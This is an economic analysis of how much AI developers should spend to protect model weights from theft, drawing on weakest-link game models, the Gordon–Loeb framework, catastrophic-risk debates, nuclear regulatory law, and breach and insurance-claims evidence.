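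In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian studied a simpler contest in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. What each side does depends on the ratio of its cost per unit of effort to the value it places on winning. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacker still finds it worthwhile to keep attacking.

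The all-or-nothing result arises partly because each unit of effort in the model costs the same as the last. But it shows why a developer may value its weights too little to deter an attacker. If a unit of effort costs both sides the same, a state that values the weights at $3 billion won't give up against a developer that would lose only $2 billion. In practice, wages, skills and legal risks differ between the two sides, so their ratios of value to cost are much harder to compare.

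Varian also examined defence by several parties, comparing it to defending a city with walls. If the strength of the whole wall matters, security depends on everyone's combined effort. If the attacker can climb over the lowest point, security depends on whoever does least. If there are several walls, one behind another, security depends only on the highest.

The most worrying case for weights in rented data centres is when security depends on the weakest defence. The developer, the data centre's operator and its equipment suppliers may each control a different way in. An attacker can choose any of these routes, and strengthening the defence on one does not protect the others. Varian found that the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of security for everyone, because no other party gains by making more effort than it does. When costs differ, adding more parties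 makes the system less reliable.

Making a party pay for the losses it causes does not fully solve this problem, because someone who expects full compensation has little reason to take care. Varian showed that courts would also need to set a standard of due care and require payment only from parties who fell short of it. This suggests that a developer may do better to spend part of its security budget on bringing its partners up to an agreed standard than on strengthening its own systems further.

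### Waiting to see which attack succeeds

A defender may also not know where the weakest links are. Böhme and Moore (2010), for example, describe how fraud changed when British banks replaced card signatures with PINs. Fraud in shops fell, but criminals cloned British cards and used them at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud in purchases made without the card present rose sharply. The banks had not foreseen how quickly criminals would switch.

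Böhme and Moore modelled this as a repeated game, which they call the iterated weakest link. A defender faces 25 kinds of attack and can block each by paying for a matching defence. The defender knows only roughly what each attack costs to carry out. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest unblocked attack if it is profitable. The defender can then block that attack before the next round.

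They compared a defender who has to buy all defences at the start with one who can add more after each round. In their example, the asset is worth $1 million and each attack causes a loss of $25,000.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | One chance: defences bought | Rounds with an attack | ROSI | Repeated chances: defences bought at the start | Rounds with an attack | ROSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
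| None | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| High | 0 | 100% | – | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| Very high | 0 | 100% | – | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

With moderate uncertainty, a defender who can wait buys fewer defences at the start and suffers more attacks, but gets a better return. Each attack reveals a weak link, so the defender wastes less money on unneeded defences. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches are a side effect of sensible spending. They add that this conclusion counts only the defender's own costs, and that governments may still have to act if breaches harm other people.

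Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) give a more recent argument for adjusting spending over time in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*. They extend Gordon and Loeb's model to attacks that come in bursts, where each attack temporarily makes another more likely. The defender can raise spending when a burst begins. In their example, an organisation faces about 60 attacks a year, and adjusting its spending yields a net benefit up to 15 per cent higher than the best constant rate does. The gain is only 2.6 per cent if the organisation starts with strong security.

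Most of the benefit comes from knowing how many attacks to expect. In most of the comparisons that Callegaro and colleagues report, a defender who plans for the right average number of attacks but ignores the bursts loses less than 1 per cent of the net benefit. A defender who plans for fewer than half the true number loses more, and the adaptive policy does 8 to 11 per cent better than that plan when the defender starts with no security investment.

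Both models fit a bank much better than a developer guarding its weights, because they treat a successful attack as a loss that can be repeated. In Böhme and Moore's example, each successful attack does $25,000 of damage, a fortieth of the asset's value, so learning where the weak link is can easily be worth the loss. A developer whose weights are stolen has little left to protect by the time it learns this. It may not even learn it, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

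The developer of a single valuable model is closer to the defender with only one chance than to the defender who can wait. In the table, the defender with one chance buys 12 defences under moderate uncertainty, three more than the defender who can wait. Under high uncertainty it buys none, because it can't tell which defences would matter. This is another formal argument for the pessimist, but it again depends on the stakes. A defender who could lose the whole $1 million to one attack would have much more reason to block all 25 kinds of attack than one who could lose $25,000.

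Waiting still makes some sense across several generations of models, because a developer can learn from an attack on an older model, or on another company, how to protect its next model. It can also look for weak links before an attacker does. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest link model to include security engineering done before a system goes into use, which reduces the defender's uncertainty about flaws and makes attacks more expensive.

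Böhme and Moore's figures suggest how valuable such information could be to a defender with only one chance. Without any uncertainty, the defender would buy 11 defences and suffer no attacks, instead of buying none and suffering an attack in every round. Testing can't remove all uncertainty about what a state might try, but when the loss is irreversible, finding a weak link by testing costs much less than waiting for a theft to expose it.

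## Where weighing costs against benefits breaks down for catastrophic or shared losses

The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model counts only its own losses and has a fair idea of their size and likelihood. But the theft of a frontier model could mostly harm people outside the company that developed it, and nobody knows how bad the worst case could be. Some critics would require a certain level of protection whatever it costs. Others point out that a developer that can't protect a model doesn't have to build it.

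### Losses that fall on other people

In the invented case used to illustrate the Gordon–Loeb model, a theft costs the developer $2 billion and the best security budget is $90 million. Suppose now that the theft does $20 billion of damage altogether, of which $18 billion falls on people outside the company. Everything else stays the same. The best budget for society as a whole is

z* = (√(αvL) − 1) ÷ α = (√1,000 − 1) × $10 million ≈ $306 million

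The table compares the two budgets, with amounts of money rounded to the nearest $10 million.

| | Budget of $90 million | Budget of $306 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft | 5% | 1.6% |
| Developer's spending plus its own expected loss | $190 million | $340 million |
| Expected loss to everyone else | $900 million | $280 million |
| Total | $1,090 million | $620 million |

The larger budget saves outsiders about $620 million but leaves the developer about $150 million worse off. A company that looks after its shareholders will therefore choose the smaller budget. The White House Council of Economic Advisers calls this "rational underinvestment" in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018).

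The total loss has risen tenfold, but the best budget has only slightly more than tripled, because each further dollar buys less protection. An analyst who misjudges the public's loss by a factor of ten would therefore get the budget wrong by a factor of about three. Gordon and Loeb, with Lucyshyn and Zhou, extended their ceiling to cover outsiders' losses in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015). They found that counting these losses should raise a firm's budget by no more than 37 per cent of the expected loss to outsiders. In the example, that limit is $3.3 billion and the actual rise is $216 million, so the ceiling is again little help in choosing a budget.

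Some of the developer's losses are not losses to society. If a rival uses stolen weights to sell a cheaper service, the developer loses money but its former customers save some. An analyst estimating the social loss should exclude that part of the $2 billion, but allow for the chance that frequent thefts would discourage companies from training new models.

The objection about externalities is thus an argument for using a bigger figure for L, but getting a developer to act on that figure is harder. Nevo points out in an essay for the American think tank IFP that a company that spends heavily on security is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same. Lawsuits could make developers pay for harm to outsiders. In *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, Farrow and Szanton (2016) examined legal cases to gauge how large such harm is and how much of it the law makes firms bear. But lawsuits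 can do only so much about the largest losses, because no court can make a company pay more than it owns.

Governments and industry bodies have often used security rules instead. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compared American rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records, the electricity grid and other sectors. All the rules aimed to change firms' own cost-benefit calculations, some through rewards such as access to government contracts, and others through penalties or bad publicity. In the invented case, a penalty would have to cost the developer more than $150 million on average to make the larger budget worthwhile. If inspectors caught one offender in three, the fine would have to exceed $450 million.

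Such rules have a mixed record. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people, the electricity industry set up voluntary standards. Some companies didn't fully follow them, and in 2005 Congress made them enforceable. The office that enforces health-data rules lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. Some of the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses passed.

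The rules for chemical sites come closest to what a regulator might want for model weights, because they were meant to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly hurt outsiders. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of such a site. Yet the department in charge left its cybersecurity guidance unchanged for more than a decade, and its legal authority to enforce the rules expired in 2023.

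Mitch and colleagues had too little data on security outcomes to say which kind of regime works best. They expect government-enforced standards to offer the best protection against states but to cost the industry most. Strict rules could also keep smaller companies out of the market or help foreign competitors that don't have to follow them, and the calculation should include these harms.

### When nobody can put a limit on the damage

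A loss of $20 billion is large, but an analyst can still budget for it. If the loss were $2 trillion, the same formula would give a best budget of about $3.2 billion. For $200 trillion, it would be about $32 billion. Each hundredfold rise in the loss raises the budget roughly tenfold, so without an upper limit on the loss, an analyst can't set one for spending.

The usual answer, that the worst outcomes are too unlikely to affect the average much, is true only if their probability falls faster than the damage rises. The next table uses invented figures for five possible outcomes of a theft, each ten times worse than the one before. In one version each outcome is 20 times less likely than the one before, and in the other it is only five times less likely.

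| Damage | Chance, falling 20-fold | Adds to expected loss | Chance, falling 5-fold | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1% | $100 million | 1% | $100 million |
| $100 billion | 0.05% | $50 million | 0.2% | $200 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.0025% | $25 million | 0.04% | $400 million |
| $10 trillion | 0.000125% | $12.5 million | 0.008% | $800 million |
| $100 trillion | 0.00000625% | $6.25 million | 0.0016% | $1,600 million |

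If the chance falls 20-fold with each row, the expected loss never reaches $200 million, however many rows the analyst adds. If it falls five-fold, each row adds twice as much as the last, so the total depends entirely on where the analyst stops. Past experience is little help in telling the two cases apart, because they differ mainly in events nobody has seen.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Weitzman (2009) argued that this problem is very hard to avoid. Suppose that people's future consumption varies around an average in a bell curve. They could safely ignore the far ends of the curve if they knew its width, but they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and it may be much greater than it looks. Allowing for that possibility makes extreme outcomes far more likely than in the original bell curve. More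 data reduces this effect, but no finite amount removes it.

Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are, without any upper limit. As outcomes get worse, the value of that unit then rises faster than their probability falls. Its average value is therefore infinite, so people should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to guarantee one more unit in the future. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

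Weitzman got a finite answer by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum, which he derived from estimates of how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. Ordinary estimates gave a minimum of 1 per cent of today's consumption, while a figure ten times higher, to reflect the value of civilisation and not just one life, gave 0.1 per cent. But the answer then depends heavily on the minimum, which nobody knows how to choose. Weitzman thought that the only legitimate way to avoid this problem was to have strong reasons, known in advance, for believing that total damage is limited.

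A developer has such a reason if it counts only its own losses, since it can't lose more than it is worth. Whether the public has one depends on the model. A thief who used stolen weights for payment fraud could do only so much damage, but if the weights could help design a pandemic, nobody might be able to put a confident upper limit on the harm. Weitzman didn't discuss the theft of AI models, but he included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of possible global disasters. He thought climate change was more worrying than the others, partly because scientists know so little about its extremes. They can estimate the risk from asteroids much better because they know something about asteroid orbits and how often large ones have hit the Earth. By that standard, the risk from the theft of a frontier model is more like the risk from climate change than the risk from asteroids.

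Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that zero consumption is infinitely bad. If that were true, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny its chance of hitting the Earth, but real societies don't behave that way. He also showed that a "fat tail", in which probabilities fall relatively slowly, isn't enough for the theorem to hold. Both versions in the table above have fat tails, but only one has an expected loss that keeps growing.

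In Nordhaus's simplified version, the theorem holds only if people's aversion to risk, on a standard scale, is greater than 1 + k, where k measures how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse. He estimated k from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The worst was in Liberia, where output per person fell by 89 per cent between 1984 and 1994. His estimates ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. If k is 3, people's aversion to risk would have to be greater than 4, and Weitzman considered 2 plausible. However, these figures are weak evidence about a disaster that strikes everywhere at once, because a ruined country can still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it.

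Nordhaus's most useful point for a security budget is that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If no available measure would prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes are irrelevant to deciding what to buy. Suppose a stolen model could help someone start a pandemic, but a freely available model will offer the same help nine months later. Preventing the theft then delays that help by nine months, which may be valuable, but the benefit is much smaller than the full cost of a pandemic.

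Weitzman and Nordhaus ended up closer than this exchange suggests. Weitzman warned against being so "overawed" by the theorem that one abandons cost-benefit analysis, but also against carrying on as usual. Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to any particular model. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) concluded that no universal rule determines when the method applies.

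A developer can still make many good decisions without knowing the size of the loss. If two measures each cost $50 million, and one lowers the chance of theft from 5 per cent to 3 while the other lowers it only to 4, the first is better whether a theft would cost $2 billion or $200 trillion. Comparing measures by the risk they remove per dollar is enough to spend a given budget well, but not to decide how large the budget should be.

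### Standards that ignore cost

If nobody can calculate the right budget, a government could decide how much risk is acceptable and require companies to meet that standard. American nuclear law is a well-developed example. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Under a rule the NRC adopted in 1985, it could generally order a safety improvement at an already licensed plant only if the improvement would make the public substantially safer and its benefits justified its cost.

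The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the rule in court and won. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) divided nuclear safety into two tiers. Up to the level of adequate protection, the NRC had to ignore cost. Above that level, it could order further improvements and could use strict cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to do so. The NRC had already accepted that a plant couldn't use cost as an excuse for missing an existing standard, but it wanted to consider cost when tightening the standard. The court ruled that cost couldn't be considered in either case. One of the three judges didn't join the majority's discussion of the lower tier because he thought the two sides didn't disagree about it.

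According to the NRC's guidelines on such improvements, a rule amended in 1988 excluded economic costs from consideration in "ensuring, defining, or redefining" adequate protection. The court upheld the amended rule, according to a legal publisher's summary, ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

The D.C. Circuit relied partly on a 1973 decision by the NRC's predecessor, which reasoned that a nuclear plant is "no safer because it is needed". This departs from cost-benefit analysis, where a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend weak security by pointing to how useful its model is.

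But adequate protection doesn't mean zero risk, as the court stressed, so regulators still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. They probably can't ignore cost entirely when they do, because a standard that no plant could afford to meet would amount to a ban.

A rough security standard can do better than a developer's carefully calculated budget, but an extremely strict one can do much worse. In the invented case, a regulator that required a residual risk of 1 per cent would make the developer spend $490 million, more than the social optimum of $306 million. Spending and expected losses would total $690 million, which is $70 million more than the best possible result but $400 million less than if the developer chose for itself. Any standard between 5 per cent and 0.5 per cent would do better than the developer's own choice, but at 0.1 per cent the total would exceed $5 billion.

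A regulator can't observe the chance of theft directly, so it would have to require particular measures, or a security level such as SL4, and hope that they reduced the risk as much as intended.

### The break-even test

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, took the opposite view of public safety. They argued that even spending against terrorism should have to justify its cost, and that officials who give in to fear may waste money that could save more lives elsewhere. They didn't try to start from the probability of an attack, which is the hardest figure to estimate. Instead they calculated how many attacks there would have to be for the spending to pay for itself:

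attacks needed per year = yearly cost ÷ (share of risk removed × loss per attack)

They applied this to the increase in American spending on domestic counter-terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they put at $75 billion a year. They assumed that the extra money halved the total risk, which they considered generous.

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed to justify $75 billion a year |
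|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year |
| 11 September attacks, 2001 | $200 billion | Three every four years |
| Nuclear bomb in a port | $1 trillion | One every seven years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | One every 33 years |

These are the attacks that would have to occur if there were no counter-terrorism measures. Mueller and Stewart found such numbers implausible. They counted 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States in the 12 years after 2001, with 19 deaths. The FBI's counter-terrorism work, which costs $3 billion a year, did much better in the test. If it removed 90 per cent of the risk, it would pay for itself by preventing one attack like those of 11 September every 60 years.

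The test is least useful in the last row. Nobody can tell from the record whether terrorists would set off a nuclear bomb in New York once in 33 years or once in 3,000. Mueller and Stewart thought it very unlikely, but a reader who disagreed could accept all their arithmetic and still support the spending. They also left out the cost of the wars that followed the 2001 attacks, and including it would raise the value of preventing such an attack.

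For model weights, a similar test can show how bad a theft would have to be to justify a given measure. Raising the budget in the invented case from $90 million to $306 million costs $216 million and lowers the chance of theft by about 3.4 percentage points. The increase pays for itself if a theft would do more than about $6.3 billion of damage. A regulator only needs to decide whether the damage would exceed that figure, not whether it would be $20 billion or $200 billion.

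The same method works for the most ambitious defences. IFP's essay estimates that building data centres to SL5 would take tens of billions of dollars. Suppose one such facility costs $30 billion, lasts ten years and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Ignoring running costs and interest, it breaks even if a theft would do $37.5 billion of damage. That would be the expected damage if a theft had slightly less than a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster as costly as the 11 September attacks. People will disagree about whether that chance is plausible, but this is more manageable than a disagreement about the whole range of possible catastrophes.

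A break-even test removes the need to estimate the loss, but the user still has to estimate the risk without the facility (10 per cent) and with it (2 per cent). Those two estimates are the test's weak point. If the facility cut the risk only from 10 per cent to 8, the break-even loss would rise to $150 billion.

### The choice not to create the model

Unlike a bank, which has to hold money, a developer can decide not to train a model. It can also train a less capable one, wait until it has better security, or delete the weights of a model that proves too dangerous to keep. A developer that sets its security budget after deciding to build leaves these options out.

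Ignoring harm to outsiders can lead a company to build models that it shouldn't, as well as to protect them too little. In the invented case, even with the best security budget of $306 million, the model costs society about $620 million in security and expected losses. If its benefits to everyone, after the costs of training and running it, are worth only $500 million, the best policy is not to have the model. If they are worth $800 million, the model is worth having with a budget of $306 million but not with the $90 million that the developer would choose, because the total cost would then be $1,090 million. The developer bears only $190 million of that cost, so it might build the model anyway.

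The order of decisions matters too. Once a company has spent $1 billion on training, it will be reluctant to delete the model, and a regulator may be reluctant to insist. American nuclear law has faced the same problem. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1961, three unions objected to a permit that let a company build a reactor before the regulator had found that it would be safe to operate. They argued that the regulator would find it hard to refuse an operating licence after the company had spent so much. The Supreme Court let construction go ahead, but held that the company was building at its own risk, so the money already spent could not count in favour of the licence. In a passage quoted by the D.C. Circuit, the Court warned of the possibility that "an operating license will never be issued".

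Economists would agree that a developer deciding whether to keep a model should compare its future benefits with the risk of future theft, and ignore what training cost. A developer that expects to find this difficult has a reason to decide before training what level of security each kind of model will need, and what to do if it can't provide that level.

If a developer decides not to build a model, people lose whatever it would have done for them, including any help in finding and repairing software flaws. The public may also gain little safety if a less careful company soon trains a similar model. One developer's restraint is therefore worth most when others can't quickly match the model or have agreed to hold back as well.

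Developers and governments can also make the choice less stark by preparing early. According to IFP's essay, no existing facility can both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Protecting them to that standard would still take years. The essay proposes developing the technology now, without requiring anyone to use it immediately, and building small secure facilities that could take in a model found to be dangerous after training.

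Funding early research on secure facilities is like paying for an option, and a break-even test also applies. Suppose that shelving a very capable model costs society $5 billion a year in lost benefits, and that $1 billion of early research would make secure facilities available two years sooner. The research is worthwhile if the chance of needing them is more than 10 per cent.

### Which objections reject the method

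Counting harm to outsiders changes the size of the loss, and considering whether to build the model at all adds options. Neither is a reason to stop comparing costs with benefits. Weitzman's argument is a stronger objection, because the calculation can't produce a best budget if the damage has no credible limit. Even then, a developer can compare security measures by how much risk each removes per dollar.

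Only a standard set without regard to cost rejects the trade-off itself, and only up to a chosen level of safety. The best reason for such a standard is fairness rather than uncertainty about the numbers. Cost-benefit analysis adds the gains of a developer and its customers to the losses of strangers as if they all belonged to one person. Strangers who never agreed to the risk can reasonably object even if the total is positive. A government that accepts this objection can set a minimum level of security for the most dangerous models and use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much more protection to require.

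## What breach and insurance data show about the return on security

The calculations so far have relied on assumptions about how much a security measure lowers the chance of theft. Economists and insurers have tried to estimate this for ordinary companies by studying what breaches cost, which companies claim on their insurance, and how companies with a given measure fare compared with those without it.

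### What breaches cost

Romanosky (2016), a policy researcher at RAND, studied more than 12,000 incidents at American firms, including data breaches, privacy violations and phishing. The typical incident cost a firm about 0.4 per cent of its annual revenue, or around $200,000 (Anderson, *New Study Casts Doubt on Data Breach Cost Estimates*). Two years earlier, a Ponemon Institute survey of 314 companies in ten countries put the cost of a breach at $3.5 million (Insurance Journal, 2016).

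A survey and a collection of incident records cover different firms, so the two figures may not match. Losses of this kind are also so uneven that the typical loss and the average loss can differ tenfold within the same data. Suppose 99 firms lose $200,000 each and one loses $200 million. The typical loss is $200,000, the average is $2.2 million, and a single firm accounts for 91 per cent of the total. A study that misses that firm will report a much lower average.

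Pain and Romanosky (2026), writing for the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, report that the median yearly loss from a breach grew from $190,000 to nearly $3 million over 15 years. The worst tenth of losses in 2024 averaged more than $28 million.

Security spending can't save a firm more than breaches would cost it, and based on figures like these, that cost looked low in 2016. Schneier (2016), in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, objected that such figures leave out the often substantial costs to other people. He saw the low cost to companies as a sign of market failure, which is again the argument about externalities.

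The largest losses matter most for a comparison with model weights. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations. They ranked these events by number of victims, giving more weight to years with fewer claims. They did not rank them by payout, which is a poor measure of damage because insurers pay nothing below the deductible or above the policy's limit.

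Events ten times as large were only five to seven times as rare. If damage grows in proportion to the number of victims, each tenfold increase in size therefore adds 1.4 to 2 times as much to the expected loss as the previous one. The total then depends on how large the largest possible event is, as in the earlier discussion of catastrophic losses. Henderson and colleagues extrapolate to an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data, which they expect about once in 206 years at a cost of $100 billion to $250 billion. That forecast goes far beyond their evidence, which includes only four events that ranked as catastrophes.

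### How a good measure can look useless

A firm can't work out what a security measure would save from the cost of a breach alone. Comparing firms that have the measure with firms that don't can make an effective measure look harmful. In the invented example below, a measure halves the yearly chance of a breach for every firm that adopts it. Criminals attack banks much more often than shops, and most banks have adopted the measure while most shops haven't.

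| | Banks breached | Shops breached | All firms breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the measure | 180 of 900 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 185 of 1,000 (18.5%) |
| Without it | 40 of 100 (40%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |

Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the measure makes breaches more likely. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk*, reviewed the empirical literature and showed how simple statistics produce results like this, in which more security spending appears to lead to more compromises. Once researchers allow for how much a firm attracts attackers and how much of it is exposed to them, they find that security matters. Woods and Böhme also warn that studying only the harm from attacks "breeds fatalism", which fairly describes how some people come to think that weights can't be protected.

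Real banks resemble the ones in the table. *The Drivers of Cyber Risk* found that the financial sector faces more attacks than other sectors but loses less on average, and attributes this to the sector's heavier spending on security.

Timing causes a separate problem, because firms buy security after an attack. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) matched 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. It counted how many of five basic security functions, such as detecting an attack or recovering from one, each firm's products covered. In 2018 the two groups were almost identical, at 1.54 and 1.51. By 2022 the attacked firms had reached 2.42 and the others 1.93. A researcher who looked only at 2022 would find that the attacked firms had more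 security.

In 2018, the firms that later suffered attacks had about as many security products as the other firms. This is only weak evidence against the products, because a count of them doesn't measure how well a firm runs them, and 102 pairs are too few to detect a modest benefit.

### A correction for who gets attacked

The most careful attempt to avoid both problems uses a compulsory government survey in Israel. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues studied 993 firms that knew of security guidance the country's cyber directorate published in 2017. In 2020 and 2021, the firms reported which of 20 precautions they took and whether they had to deal with an attack in the past year. The six basic precautions were strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, encryption, and using only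 software that its maker still supports.

Firms with all six precautions were about 10 percentage points more likely to report an incident, even after allowing for size, industry and internet use. Gandal and colleagues then used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that leads firms to take precautions but has no other connection with attacks. They chose whether the firm had fully implemented the 2017 guidance.

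They estimate that firms that had implemented the guidance were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six precautions than similar firms that hadn't, and about 5.8 points less likely to report an incident. If the six precautions explain that whole difference, then having all of them lowers the chance of an incident by 5.8 ÷ 0.154, or about 38 points. For large firms that sell online and use cloud services, the risk would fall from 80 to 42 per cent.

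A fall of 38 points would be remarkable for six cheap precautions, and there are reasons to doubt its size. A firm that follows government guidance exactly is probably careful in other ways that surveys don't measure, and the estimate includes the effect of all that care. Gandal and colleagues instead expect the estimate to be too small, because some firms will have implemented the guidance only after an attack. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from a fall of 81 points to a rise of 5. An earlier draft, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022), estimated that four basic precautions cut the risk from 69 per cent to 21 per cent.

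Gandal and colleagues have good evidence that precautions help, but the survey counted attempted attacks as well as successful ones, and only about a tenth of the firms that had dealt with an incident reported any harm. Calculating a return on security investment from their result would therefore require knowing how much harm the precautions prevented and what they cost.

### Evidence from insurance claims

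An insurance claim is better evidence of harm than a survey answer, because somebody lost money. The British government uses claims data to promote Cyber Essentials, a certificate for organisations that have five kinds of basic technical protection. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites a finding from the National Cyber Security Centre that certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech from October 2024, a British minister gave a figure of 92 per cent and said the government could now prove the scheme worked.

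The certificate probably did not cause all of that. According to The Record, about 31,000 organisations held one in early 2024, fewer than 1 per cent of those eligible. Those few are likely to be unusually careful. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders, most of whom thought they would have adopted the protections anyway. Their worry about falling victim to an attack averaged 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 among organisations that had never held a certificate. A fair test would give the certificate to some applicants at random and make others wait.

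Laboratory-style tests of the scheme have a different weakness. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of which measures work, describes one in which researchers drew 200 known software flaws at random and checked them against four imaginary firms. Of these, 137 could have affected the firms, and the scheme's protections fully or partly dealt with 98.5 per cent of those. But real attackers use the flaws that work best, about 5 per cent of all known flaws, rather than picking at random.

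Across the 18 studies, reducing the number of ways into a system and repairing known flaws quickly were the measures most consistently associated with fewer incidents. The insurance broker Marsh, whose 2023 study had the most detail on individual measures, found that firms that had "hardened" their systems by removing unneeded features and access were 5.58 times less likely to file a claim. The ratio was 2.92 for tight control of administrators' accounts and 1.44, the lowest of all, for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a phone code.

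That last result is odd, because Microsoft found that multi-factor authentication cut the risk to individual accounts by 99 per cent. The review suggests that firms often apply it inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. It concludes that how a firm implements a measure seems to matter more than whether it has the measure.

Newer claims data fit that conclusion. Marsh McLennan, Marsh's parent company, reported in 2025 that firms which regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13 per cent less likely to suffer a serious incident. A gap that small could easily arise because firms that rehearse are better run in general. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* adds that 91 per cent of firms in the same research now had software monitoring their computers for intruders, up from 82 per cent in 2023. With nearly every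 firm using it, the share of computers it covered still separated safer firms from the rest, but simply having it no longer did. A measure that every firm has adopted can therefore look worthless in claims data even if they all depend on it.

Insurers' own results are another clue to the return on security. *Underwriting the Agent Economy (2026)* compares the 20 largest American cyber insurers by the share of premiums they spend on claims and related legal costs. Over eight years, that share averaged 29 per cent lower for the best-performing quarter of insurers than for the market as a whole. The paper attributes this partly to the security these insurers demand of customers and the advice they give. Some of the gap must also come from choosing safer customers, which doesn't make anyone safer. Scholars also suspect that insurance encourages crime, and Pain and Romanosky report that insurers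 still struggle to tell one customer's risk from another's.

Even a large reduction in risk may be worth little to a typical firm. In figures that the 2024 review takes from the insurer At-Bay, 0.19 per cent of firms running Microsoft's email software made a claim, against 0.07 per cent of those using Google's cloud service. If those are yearly rates and the software explains the whole difference, switching to Google's service would cut the risk by 0.12 percentage points, or 63 per cent. That would save a firm $240 a year on average if it faced a loss of $200,000, or $3,600 if it faced a loss of $3 million. For a developer with $2 billion at stake, the same reduction would be worth $2.4 million a year.

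### What carries over to model weights

That last figure is only an illustration, because a developer can't assume that a measure will work as well against a state as against the criminals behind most claims. State espionage barely appears in insurance data. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that the 2020 SolarWinds attack, a major event for governments and national security agencies, was "largely uninsured". A spy who only copies a file doesn't interrupt business or demand a ransom, so the victim may have nothing to claim for.

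Google's data on its own users give some idea of how much less a security measure protects against a determined attacker. The 2024 review reports that a second proof of identity tied to the user's device stopped 94 per cent of phishing attacks but only 76 per cent of targeted ones, so targeted attacks got through four times as often. This gap matters more when the loss is irreversible, because a single success is enough. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 46 per cent for phishing and 94 per cent for targeted attacks. The targeted attackers in Google's data also presumably had far fewer resources than a thousand specialists working for several years.

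The ranking of security measures probably carries over to model weights better than the sizes of their effects. Reducing the number of ways in works against states as well as criminals, because no attacker can use an entrance that doesn't exist. It also matches Brundage's argument for keeping copies of the weights away from almost everyone. But a developer that serves millions of customers can reduce its exposure only as far as its business allows. In a study of web-hosting companies in the same review, the number of addresses and domains that a company managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in how much criminals abused its network, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 per cent.

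Claims data contain nothing on several of the defences that matter most for weights. Ordinary firms have no reason to limit how fast a terabyte file can leave a building, or to buy chips that keep data encrypted during processing. Researchers also tend to study what they can scan from outside, such as web and mail servers, so they know least about internal controls. The fact that no insurer has found a benefit from such measures therefore doesn't show that they are poor value.

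### Thefts and leaks on the public record

The best substitute would be a record of model weight thefts, which an analyst could use to estimate how often they happen, but almost no data exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025. RAND counted one or two leaks of leading models by 2024. Meta's LLaMA spread online in 2023 after Meta shared it with approved researchers, and a customer's employee posted a model from the French company Mistral early the next year.

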